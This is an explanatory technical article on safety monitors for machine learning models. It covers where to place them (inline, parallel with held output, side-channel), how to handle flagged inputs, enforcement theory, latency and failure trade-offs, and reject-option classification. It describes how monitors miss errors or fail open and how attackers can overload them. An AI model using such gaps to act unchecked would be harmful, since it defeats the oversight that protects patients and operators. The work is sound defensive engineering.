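# Inline and Side-Channel Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Systems, and What to Do with Flagged Inputs

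## What a safety monitor does, and the two choices its designer makes

A safety monitor checks a machine learning model's inputs, internal signals or outputs while the model is in use, and flags cases the model may handle unsafely. Engineers can't test a model on every input it will receive, so they borrow an old idea from fault tolerance. They accept that the model will sometimes fail, and add a second, simpler component to keep the failure from doing harm. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) found the same device under several names, including safety kernel, safety bag and emergency layer.

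Besides choosing a detection method, the designer of a safety monitor has to decide where to place it and what to do with flagged inputs. The monitor can sit in the input's path, where it can block the input, or alongside the model, where it can only raise an alert. The system can block a flagged input, let it through, or hold it until a person decides.

A system for eye scans illustrates both choices. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes software that labels the tissues in a three-dimensional image of the retina and suggests one of four referrals, from "urgent" to "observation only". On 997 patients scanned with the make of machine that had supplied the training data, it got 5.5% of referrals wrong, about the same as the two best specialists in the comparison. On 116 patients scanned with another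 manufacturer's machine, the error rate rose to 46.6%. These patients had the same kinds of disease, but tissue looked different in the new images, and the software labelled some of it as retinal layers that were not there.

Adding just 152 scans from the new machine to the training data reduced the error rate to 3.4%. But the researchers knew they had changed machines. A working clinic can install a new scanner without anyone thinking about the software that processes its scans. The system has no fifth output for scans it cannot handle, so it would keep suggesting referrals, nearly half of them wrong. More recently, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports substantial drops in performance on mammograms from unfamiliar scanners, with the size of the drop varying by scanner.

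### Why the model's own confidence is not enough

Most classifiers attach a number between 0 and 1 to each answer, which people usually read as confidence. This number often does not fall far enough when the model is likely to be wrong. If it did, a designer would hardly need anything else. For example, in *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, a model's accuracy dropped from 99.7% on images taken under controlled conditions to 32% on images from the field, but its average confidence on the field images was still about 80%.

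Medical images show the same pattern. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested two chest X-ray classifiers, trained on one hospital system's images, on images from another. The AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Average confidence on the wrong answers was between 0.70 and 0.83. The study also tested temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It fitted the constant on images from the first hospital system, where the models were slightly underconfident, so the correction pushed every probability towards 0 or 1. On the second system's images, this raised the confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of model and disease.

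How serious the problem is depends on the model. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* compares three designs on scans where they failed completely. Two had average top probabilities of 0.41 to 0.46, low enough to serve as a warning, but the third averaged about 0.98. In general image recognition, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer models tend to be underconfident on familiar images and that their confidence tracks accuracy better as the images become less familiar. They warn that such findings carry over poorly to biomedical data. Confidence is therefore a usable signal only if the designer has checked how it behaves on the inputs that matter.

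### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

The scans from the new machine were out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the model was trained. A leg X-ray uploaded to a chest classifier by mistake is another example. Inputs can differ from the training data to varying degrees. When De Fauw and colleagues tried a third make of scanner on a small set of patients, the original system's error rate was 16.4%, still high but far below the 46.6% on the new machine.

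Many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, on the assumption that these are unsafe. Ferreira and colleagues dispute this assumption because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs well and also makes mistakes on familiar ones. They would judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's wrong answers. The evidence supports both of their points. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026), on photographs of skin conditions, describes valid images, taken in an unfamiliar way, that outlier detectors do not flag but the model gets wrong.

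Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) show the opposite error in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*. They altered the internal signals of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the outputs could not change. A monitor of the internal signals raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. These monitors compared batches of 200 images, but a monitor that judges single scans can also correctly detect a change that does no harm.

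### From score to flag

A monitor computes a score *s*(*x*) for each input *x* and flags the input when the score exceeds a threshold *t* that the designer sets. If a low score means danger, as with confidence, the monitor flags inputs that score below the threshold instead. The chest X-ray system in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* computes four scores, including the highest probability the model gives to any disease and the distance between the image's internal features and those of the training images. Another common score is the rebuilding error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images. The error is large for strange images because the network rebuilds them badly.

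Two rates describe how well a threshold works. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. The miss rate is the share of hazardous cases that it lets through. Suppose a clinic processes 1,000 scans and the model would misread 50 of them. With a low threshold, the monitor might flag 45 of those 50, along with 190 of the 950 harmless scans. That is a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If the designer raises the threshold, the monitor might flag only 30 of the 50 and 19 of the 950. The false alarm rate drops to 2%, but the miss rate rises to 40%. Changing the threshold *t* cannot lower both rates at once, so lowering both requires a better score.

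The example also shows that an acceptable false-alarm rate can still produce too many flags. At the low threshold, 190 of the 235 flagged scans, about four in five, are false alarms because harmless scans far outnumber harmful ones.

Both rates depend on what the evaluator counts as harmless. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) tested a monitor on ordinary lung scans from scanner manufacturers left out of its training data, one manufacturer at a time. The monitor flagged 9 to 10% of these scans. An ensemble version flagged only 1 to 3%, but separated ordinary scans from foreign ones slightly less well overall. The test counted these flags as mistakes because it treated a new make of scanner as harmless, whereas for the retinal system, a flag on every scan from the new machine would have been welcome.

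### Where a monitor can take its measurements

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors that are separate from the model by the data they use:

- Inputs, such as the raw scan. These checks are good at finding sensor faults and odd lighting. Simple ones miss subtler changes, such as an object of a kind the model has never met. They do not depend on the model, so a separate team can build them.
- Internal signals, such as the activity of a network's hidden layers. They carry a great deal of information about how the model is processing the case, but there is no settled rule for choosing the layer, and results vary from one dataset to the next.
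- Outputs, such as confidence, or consistency over time. An object that keeps appearing and disappearing in successive video frames is probably an error.
- Other sensors, such as a laser rangefinder that checks a camera. They work well for questions of shape and position, and offer little help with a question such as whether a retina is diseased.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) gives a similar list and adds the surrounding environment, which may no longer match the developers' assumptions.

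The retinal system ran five copies of its tissue-labelling network, and their maps differed strongly on scans from the new machine. De Fauw and colleagues noted that the copies could serve for automated quality control. But a monitor using this internal signal must wait until the first half of the system has run, and one using the referral must wait until the end. A check on the input can finish before the model starts, so it gives the designer the full choice of placement, but it carries no information about the particular model's blind spots. Ferreira and colleagues think an input check works best where the intended operating conditions are clear and the model is reliable within them.

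### Placements and responses

An inline monitor checks each input before the model receives it, and the model receives only the inputs that the monitor passes. The monitor can therefore block an input, but checking adds delay, and a failure in the monitor can disrupt the system.

A side-channel monitor receives a copy of the scan and raises alerts while the model carries on. (The name has nothing to do with side-channel attacks in computer security, in which an attacker works out secrets from traces such as a device's timing or power use.)

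In an intermediate arrangement, the parallel check with held output, the monitor and model run at the same time, but the system releases the model's result only after the monitor's verdict. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes a "supervisor" pattern that also holds back output. When a prediction looks too uncertain, the system keeps it from the components that would have used it.

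Research offers less guidance on what to do after a monitor flags an input. Ferreira and colleagues report that most studies go no further than raising a basic flag. A designer can choose among three policies. Under a reject policy, the system does not produce or use the model's answer, and a fallback takes over. Under a continue policy, the model processes the flagged input anyway, with a log entry, a warning or extra caution. Under a human-decided override, a person decides whether the flagged input goes ahead, and may overrule the monitor.

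In an override, a person only decides whether the model's answer should count. People can also have other roles in such a system, which are easy to confuse with this one. Weiss and Tonella give the example of a medical image that goes to a doctor because the model is too uncertain. This is a reject policy with the doctor as fallback, since the doctor makes the diagnosis without using the model's answer. Ashmore and colleagues point out that a person can also act as the monitor.

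For a flagged scan, the combinations work out as follows.

| Placement | Reject | Continue | Human-decided override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | The model never receives the scan; a doctor reads it unaided. | The model processes the scan after the check, and the result carries a warning. | The scan waits in front of the model until a person admits or refuses it. |
| Parallel check with held output | The model processes the scan, but the system discards the result. | The system releases the result with a warning once the verdict is in. | The finished result waits until a person releases or discards it. |
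| Side-channel | The monitor cannot do this alone; something downstream must act on the alert. | The result goes out at once, and the alert goes to a log or to staff. | A person can review the case afterwards, but can stop the result only if a later step waits. |

A side-channel monitor fits awkwardly with a reject policy. By the time the alert arrives, the referral may already be in a doctor's inbox, and the monitor cannot take it back. A designer who wants rejection must add a downstream step that can withhold the output, such as a booking system or a clerk that checks for alerts before sending letters. If that step always waits for the monitor's result, the system has become a parallel check with held output. Otherwise, rejection works only if the alert arrives before the output is acted on, which may allow hours for a referral letter but only a fraction of a second for a steering command.

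Without such a step, a side-channel alert can still protect later patients. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) graphs weekly scores for a triage tool on images from one scanner, though the graph may be an illustration rather than a record of a real event. The scores measure drift in the tool's predictions, so this is an output monitor. The scanner gets a software update in week 6, and the score crosses its threshold in week 7. Staff pause the tool, correct the way it prepares the images, and return it to normal service by week 10. The alert changed nothing for the scans processed between the update and the pause unless someone went back to them.

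## Placement in theory: what a monitor can stop, and what it costs in time and reliability

Network engineers faced the placement choice long before anyone monitored a machine learning model. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards institute NIST, describes two ways to install a sensor that looks for attacks in network traffic. All traffic must pass through an inline sensor, as it does through a firewall, so the sensor can block whatever looks like an attack. A passive sensor analyzes a copy of the traffic from a switch port or a tap on the cable.

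A passive sensor can still try to interrupt an attack by sending each machine a message that looks like the other closing the connection. These messages often arrive too late, because the sensor must first read and recognise the attack, then get its own packets across the network. It can also tell a firewall to block similar traffic from then on, but this doesn't stop packets that have already arrived. In its guide, NIST advises installing sensors inline to block attacks and passively otherwise. The guide is old, and NIST has retired a draft update, but this advice still applies because it depends only on the order of events.

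The choice need not be permanent. Some sensors have a simulation mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking it. Administrators can study the false alarms before they turn blocking on.

Runtime verification, the field that checks running programs against formal rules, has the same distinction under other names. In synchronous monitoring, the program pauses at each relevant step until the monitor returns a verdict. In asynchronous monitoring, the program sends the monitor a record of the step and keeps running, so the monitor may be several steps behind. Research on such monitors has produced theorems about what blocking ones can and cannot guarantee.

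### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

These theorems concern a program's actions, not a model's inputs. Applying them to the retinal clinic means treating "the model processes this scan" or "the clinic receives this referral" as the action.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. One example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the first read, then halts the program at the first attempt to send.

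Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a rule is a safety property if every run σ that breaks it has a step *i* such that the first *i* steps of σ, followed by any continuation τ, also break it. The proof relies on three constraints on the monitor. It observes one run at a time, so each run must pass or fail on its own. It cannot see future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the chance that later steps will repair it. And it must halt a bad run after finitely many steps, so every violation must be detectable by some finite step.

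A rule such as "every request eventually gets an answer" fails this test. However long a customer has waited, the answer could still come at the next step, and halting the program won't produce it. Schneider describes a monitor for online sales that can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but can't make the seller deliver. In the same way, an inline monitor can guarantee that no flagged scan leads to an automatic referral, but it can't guarantee that the patient gets a referral at all, so the clinic needs a fallback.

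Extra blocking never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that blocks everything satisfies the theorem. Schneider acknowledged that a stricter rule than necessary can do significant harm, but the definition of a safety property does not account for that harm. A proof that a monitor enforces its rule is therefore no evidence about false alarms.

### Holding actions back until they are safe

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) sets two requirements for a monitor. Soundness means that everything the outside world observes obeys the rule, and transparency means that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. In a safety monitor, a miss breaks soundness, and a false alarm that leads to a rejection breaks transparency.

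They also let the monitor do more than halt the program. A suppression automaton can skip a single action and let the program continue, and an insertion automaton can add actions of its own. An edit automaton can do both, so it can also replace one action with another.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that the extra abilities let a monitor enforce more rules. One such rule is that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record. A program that has taken three actions without writing the record is breaking the rule so far, but it can still comply by writing the record later. A monitor that can only halt has to stop the program at the first action, so it also stops programs that would have written the record. An edit automaton can hold back the three actions while the program continues as if they had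 happened, then release them with the record once the program writes it. If the program never writes the record, the actions never take effect outside it. Databases do the same when they make a transaction's changes permanent only once the whole transaction is complete.

The rules that can be enforced this way are called infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do, so in a valid run the monitor keeps reaching points where it can release what it holds. These properties include every safety property and some other rules. An edit automaton can enforce any of them if doing nothing counts as valid and there is a way to decide whether any finite run is valid.

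A parallel check with held output relies on the same technique and has the same limits. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot hold back an email if the program needs the reply to continue, or an action whose effect depends on when it happens. A steering command is an example of the second kind.

### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider noticed that his monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing and the wait can still exceed ten seconds. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it.

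*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions it can only observe. In one version of the design, the program asks the monitor for permission before each controllable action and notifies it of the rest, so the system combines synchronous and asynchronous monitoring.

Two of their examples show why the division matters. A monitor can enforce the rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it has to block only the login and can simply observe the failure and the clock. It cannot enforce the rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because when the deadline passes with no delivery, it can detect the violation but has nothing to block.

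A side-channel monitor is the extreme case because it can observe actions but cannot control any of them. Under Basin and colleagues' definition, the only policy it can enforce is the one that permits everything. A downstream step that waits for the monitor, such as the clinic's booking system, adds an action that can be controlled. The last controllable step before the harm therefore matters more to a designer than where the monitor sits relative to the model.

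### Shields around a learning agent

Researchers have applied these ideas to reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Trial and error is dangerous when some errors are irreversible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) proposed a shield, a component that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions while it learns and afterwards. Like the program monitors, the shield controls actions, not inputs.

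*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) distinguishes pre-shielding, which restricts the agent's options before it chooses, from post-shielding, which checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Both are inline, since the shield constrains every action before it reaches the environment. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded agents performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned better.

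To judge an action, the shield needs a model of its possible consequences. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this on small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to cross slippery ground without falling into lava. The software builds a complete mathematical model of the grid, then computes the risk of every move from every position, based on how low the agent can still keep its probability of ever touching the lava. If a step along the edge carries a risk of 8%, a shield with a 5% threshold forbids it and one with a 10% threshold allows it. In a second grid, an opponent hunts the agent, and the shield computes risk as if the opponent always made the most dangerous move.

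Few real environments come with such a complete description. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explicitly offers no safety guarantee for an environment that does not fit the shield's assumptions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires somewhat less, because its shield estimates the probabilities while the agent is running, but the designer must still list all the states and the possible moves between them. The same paper notes that classic shields, which give unconditional guarantees, are often too conservative.

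### The verdict that the theorems take for granted

All these results assume that the monitor can tell whether the next step breaks the rule. That is reasonable for file reads and logins, but making this judgment is the hard part of monitoring a machine learning model.

An inline monitor at the retinal clinic can enforce, without exception, the rule that no scan with a score above the threshold *t* reaches the model. This rule is a safety property. The clinic cares about a different rule, that no misread scan leads to a referral, and the monitor cannot guarantee it because nobody can determine, when a scan arrives, whether the model will misread it. With the threshold that gave a miss rate of 10%, a monitor can enforce the first rule on all 1,000 scans and still let through 5 of the 50 that the model misreads. Moving the monitor inline lets it block the scans it flags, but does not make its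 flags more accurate.

Schneider's monitors also have to see every relevant action, and the program must not be able to tamper with the monitors. He warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in its code, and that a rule about sending does little unless it covers all of them. An input monitor has the same weakness if it checks only what the user submits but the model also reads documents it fetches.

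### What each placement costs in time

If a monitor takes 40 milliseconds (ms) to check an input and a model takes 100 ms to process it, an inline monitor means the answer is ready after 140 ms, because the model starts only when the check ends. In a parallel check with held output, both start at once, and the system releases the answer when both have finished, after 100 ms. OpenAI offers developers both a blocking and a parallel mode.

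With the monitor on a side channel, the answer also leaves after 100 ms, but the alert can come before or after it. The alert could come as early as 40 ms if the monitor starts immediately, but it often comes later. A monitor that reads the model's output can't start until 100 ms have passed, so its alert arrives at 140 ms. A monitor that processes copies in batches may take minutes or hours.

A parallel check delays the response only when the monitor is slower than the model. Suppose the model takes 100 ms and the monitor takes 300 ms on 1 input in 100. For those inputs, the user waits 400 ms with an inline monitor, 300 ms with a parallel check and 100 ms with a side channel.

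The parallel check also uses more computing, because an inline monitor with a reject policy prevents the model from running on flagged inputs. At the low threshold in the clinic example, the monitor flagged 235 scans in 1,000, so the inline system needs on average 40 + 0.765 × 100 = 116.5 ms of computing per scan. A parallel system that always runs the model to completion needs 140 ms. The inline system is slower to return a result, but it uses less computing when flags are common.

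#### When the model acts before the verdict

So far, we have assumed that the model does nothing to the outside world until it finishes. Suppose instead that it is an agent that can use tools, and it sends an email 20 ms into its run. The monitor's verdict arrives at 40 ms, so the system can still withhold the final answer, but the email has already gone.

To keep the protection, the designer has to hold every outward action, not just the last one. An action that is ready at time *a* then goes out at *a* or at 40 ms, whichever is later. The email waits 20 ms, and actions ready after 40 ms don't wait. If the agent can't continue until the email has gone, the whole run finishes 20 ms late, at 120 ms. Any reply to the email is a new input and needs its own check.

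Whether 20 ms matters depends on what the model controls. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in that time. If the alert comes a second after the command, the car has gone 30 metres.

#### When both share one processor

The parallel figures assume that the monitor and the model each have their own processor. A single processor takes 140 ms to run both on each input, in any order. If it switches evenly between them, the monitor finishes its 40 ms of work after 80 ms, and the model finishes after 140 ms.

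| Placement | Separate processors: verdict | Separate processors: answer | One shared processor: verdict | One shared processor: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | 40 ms | 140 ms | 40 ms | 140 ms |
| Parallel check with held output | 40 ms | 100 ms | 80 ms | 140 ms |
| Side-channel, monitor starts at once | 40 ms | 100 ms | 80 ms | 140 ms |

On shared hardware, the parallel check is no faster than the inline one, and because its result comes later, the model could act unchecked for twice as long. A side-channel monitor can avoid slowing the model if the processor gives the model priority. The model then sends its answer at 100 ms, and the monitor sends its alert at 140 ms.

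Sharing a processor also reduces how many inputs the system can handle. The model alone can process 10 inputs a second, but with the monitor on the same processor, the limit is about 7. If 8 arrive every second, the queue grows until the system has to drop something. With separate processors, the inline arrangement still handles 10 a second, because the monitor can check the next input while the model works on the current one.

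According to NIST, an overloaded passive network sensor misses some packets, so attacks may go unseen while traffic flows normally. An overloaded inline sensor drops or delays the traffic itself. NIST recommends inline sensors that can recognise overload and then either let some traffic through without a full check or drop the less important traffic. Someone must therefore decide beforehand whether the service or the check takes priority under heavy load.

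### When the monitor breaks down

The same decision comes up when the monitor stops working altogether. A system fails closed if it then blocks all inputs, and fails open if it lets them pass unchecked. Suppose the model works 99.9% of the time, the monitor works 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent.

If the system fails closed, it works only when both the model and the monitor work. Its availability is 0.999 × 0.995, or about 99.4%, which means roughly 53 hours a year without service, compared with 9 hours for the model alone. If the system fails open, availability stays at 99.9%, but nothing checks the inputs for 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year.

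The security firm McAfee offered both settings on its inline network sensors. The manual warns that with the open setting, monitoring stops and attacks can get through.

How much the unchecked hours matter depends on how good the monitor is when it's running. Suppose the clinic processes 1,000 scans a day, or 365,000 a year, and the model misreads 5% of them, or 18,250. A monitor with a 10% miss rate lets 1,825 of these through even if it never breaks down. The outages cover 91 misread scans, of which the monitor would have missed 9 anyway, so failing open adds about 82 misses, fewer than one for every 20 ordinary misses.

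Failing closed also appears to disrupt the service much less than false alarms do. The monitor's outages take away 0.5% of the service, while a reject policy with a 20% false alarm rate loses the clinic the automatic referral for one harmless scan in five. For a monitor of this quality, the designer gains more from improving the score than from deliberating over whether to fail open or closed.

An attacker can invalidate this calculation. NIST describes attacks that flood a sensor with traffic to exhaust or crash it. If the system fails open, the attacker can send the real attack through while the sensor is down, so the 0.5% of unchecked time no longer falls at random. If it fails closed, the attacker can shut down the service.

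A spare monitor reduces both problems. McAfee calls an inline sensor a single point of failure and recommends installing two. If each of two monitors works 99.5% of the time and either can do the job, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, about 13 minutes a year. A system that fails closed then returns to almost 99.9% availability.

When a side-channel monitor breaks down, the model keeps running unmonitored, as it would if an inline monitor failed open, because it doesn't wait for the side-channel monitor. An inline monitor that fails closed stops the service, and people complain within minutes, but a broken side-channel monitor may go unnoticed because operators also see no alerts when nothing is wrong. NIST describes a similar problem in networks, where a passive sensor may not receive all the traffic if someone misconfigures the switch that copies it. An operator can guard against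 unnoticed failures by regularly sending the monitor an input that should trigger an alert and checking that the alert arrives.

### When monitor and model fail on the same inputs

The last few calculations multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. They are not independent if the same malformed file can crash two copies of a monitor, or if a monitor and a model share a server whose failure stops both.

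A more serious kind of common-cause failure occurs when the monitor and the model both run normally but are wrong about the same inputs. Suppose the model misreads 50 scans in 1,000, and a general test shows that the monitor gives the wrong verdict on 10% of scans. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 5 misread scans that get past the monitor. But the number could be as high as 50 if the same blurred scans mislead both components, or zero if the monitor's mistakes all fall on scans that the model reads correctly. The general test cannot distinguish these cases. To do that, the designer has to test the monitor on inputs that the model gets wrong and that resemble the ones that will cause trouble in use.

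A monitor tends to fail on the same inputs as the model when both learned from the same training data or use the same camera, or when the monitor depends on the model's own signals. For example, a monitor that relied on the confidence of the overconfident liver-scan model would have passed most of the scans on which that model failed. A check on the raw input, built by a separate team, avoids some of these links but still depends on the same camera.

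Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, include two requirements in their design principles for industrial monitors: there should be no such shared failures, and the monitor must not itself endanger the system. They think a well-designed system should survive a single wrong answer, so they worry instead about a model that stays wrong for a while, because another component may fail during that time.

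Their monitor therefore works on three timescales. Present-time monitoring checks whether the current input or output lies within set limits. Near-past monitoring examines a window of recent behaviour and might find, for example, that an output has begun to oscillate. Near-future monitoring extends the current trend to check whether the output is about to leave its limits. The monitor runs beside the model and can use its inputs, outputs and internal signals. A separate controller receives the model's answer and the monitor's verdict and computes a final "safe output" using rules written for the application.

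Because the controller stands between the model and the rest of the system, this can work as a parallel check with held output. Holding the output doesn't help all three timescales equally. A present-time verdict can arrive while the controller is still holding the answer it concerns, but an oscillation takes several cycles to confirm. If the model answers every 100 ms and the monitor needs five answers, four doubtful ones will have gone out before it can confirm the oscillation. Near-future monitoring could make up for some of this delay by warning before the limit is crossed, but it risks false alarms when the trend doesn't continue.

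Kaakai and Raffi had built and tested only the present-time part. The model judged photographs of welds on car axles at Renault, and its accuracy dropped sharply when images were too dark, too bright or too blurred. The monitor applied fixed rules for brightness and blur. LNE, an independent French testing laboratory, tested the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught 90 to 100% of the badly degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, but 21 to 32% of its alarms were false.

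These rules don't depend on the weld classifier's training or internal signals, so they share no obvious blind spots with it. But LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image was degraded, whether or not the classifier had misjudged the weld. The test therefore didn't measure how often the classifier and the monitor fail together. The classifier could still misjudge an unusual weld in a clear, well-lit photograph without the monitor raising an alarm.

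## Response in theory: when to reject, continue or ask a person

A monitor's placement determines which responses to a flagged input are possible. The best response depends on the consequences of a wrong answer, the consequences of no answer, and the skill of the person who could decide instead.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern recognition systems that may decline to answer. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1, and a rejection cost *c*, whatever the input. If the likeliest class has probability *p*, the system's best answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *c*. Rejection is therefore cheaper when 1 − *p* > *c*, which is the same as

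*p* < 1 − *c*.

When the two sides are equal, either choice will do. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system answers only if *p* is above 0.8. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If the retinal clinic thinks one wrong referral is as bad as 50 needless readings by a doctor, *c* is 1/50, and the software should answer only when *p* exceeds 0.98.

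The rule needs the true probability, but the system has only the model's estimate. A model is calibrated if its estimates match its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it assigns 0.9. Suppose *c* is 0.2 and the model assigns 0.9 to a group of scans that it reads correctly only 70% of the time. The system answers all of them, with an average loss of 0.3 per scan, when rejecting them would have kept the loss to 0.2. With an underconfident model, the system makes the opposite mistake and sends doctors scans that the model would have read correctly.

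In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of treating a confidence score as a true probability. They had two small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the score. On medical exam questions, the smaller model was right only 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. The researchers set the penalty for asking an expert at a quarter of the penalty for an error, so the 32% chance of error made these answers worth checking if the expert was available. A system that treated the score as a true probability accepted them. Across the two models, its excess penalty over the best possible policy was 20 to 65 times that of the best method that learned the model's real accuracy. The same shortcut did reasonably well on two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide to accuracy.

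Calibration errors can also differ between classes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, if the model tends to be overconfident about "observation only", the clinic could require more confidence for that class than for "urgent".

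The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere, though. With *c* = 0.2, the system answers whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to avoid estimating probabilities. For each class, they train a classifier to judge only whether the probability of that class is above 1 − *c*, and the system rejects the input if no classifier places its class above that threshold. The training depends on *c*, so a clinic that changes *c* has to retrain the classifiers.

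### Choosing an error rate instead of a cost

Many designers can't assign a value to *c*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that disengages, where it is hard to quantify how bad a disengagement is relative to an error. The paper uses selective prediction, in which the designer chooses an acceptable error rate and the system answers as many inputs as it can within that limit.

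For a system that can decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A plot of selective risk against coverage shows every trade-off that the confidence score allows.

The earlier clinic example gives three points on such a curve. Without a monitor, the software answers all 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, or 5%. At the high threshold, it answers 951 and gets 20 wrong, or 2.1%. At the low threshold, it answers 765 and gets 5 wrong, or 0.7%.

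To find the threshold for a chosen error rate, Geifman and El-Yaniv sort a set of labelled inputs by the model's confidence. They try a threshold, count the errors among the inputs above it, and calculate the highest true error rate that is plausible given that count. If this upper bound is within the target, they try a lower threshold so that the model answers more inputs. If not, they try a higher one. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. With the error rate limited to 1%, guaranteed with 99.9% confidence, the system answered 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it answered 96%.

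The guarantee holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new scanner would void it.

This method needs a score that ranks inputs correctly, with the likely errors at the bottom, but the score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) shows why the difference between ranking and calibration matters by comparing a real system with one that ranks perfectly. At the clinic, a perfect ranking would put the 950 correctly read scans ahead of the 50 misread ones, so the software could answer 95% of scans without error. The real monitor has an error rate of 2.1% at almost the same coverage.

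Temperature scaling, the correction described earlier, does little to close this gap because it stretches or compresses the scores but rarely changes their order. A designer who uses Chow's rule may still need it to set the threshold correctly. To get a better curve, the designer needs a score that adds information, such as the disagreement among several models or features from inside the network.

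### How the rejector is connected to the model

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons to reject an input. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't reliably tell the classes apart for some inputs, perhaps because two diseases look alike on the scan, and more training data won't necessarily help. Novelty rejection covers out-of-distribution inputs. Chow's rule was made for ambiguity and can miss novel inputs, because it compares only the probabilities of the classes the model knows. A chest classifier may give one of those classes a high probability even when the image shows a leg.

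The survey also sorts systems by how the predictor is connected to the rejector, the part that decides whether to reject. The type of connection limits where a designer can place the rejector.

A separated rejector uses no information from the predictor. It usually filters inputs before they reach the predictor, which makes it an inline monitor. A designer can add it to any existing model, but it typically rejects only novel inputs because it has no access to the predictor's uncertainty.

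A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output or confidence, so it can catch ambiguous cases. But the predictor has to run first, so rejecting an input saves no computation, and a system that withholds the answer until this check finishes is as slow as one with an inline monitor.

In an integrated design, the model itself can reject an input by choosing an extra output that means "can't tell". This avoids placing a separate component in the system and waiting for its check. Training the model to predict and reject together can also improve both. However, the decision to reject is not independent of the model's answer, so a fault that corrupts the answer can also corrupt that decision.

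The first two designs can overlap. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a system in which two networks, a predictor and a rejector, train together with penalties for wrong predictions and wrong rejections, then run separately. During training, the rejector can learn which inputs the predictor gets wrong, and it can later recognise similar ones without using the predictor. An inline monitor can therefore detect inputs that a particular model is likely to get wrong, provided its designer trained it for that model.

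### When to ask a person

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. When a person handles the rejected cases, the penalty varies, because people find some cases harder than others. Research on this problem is called learning to defer.

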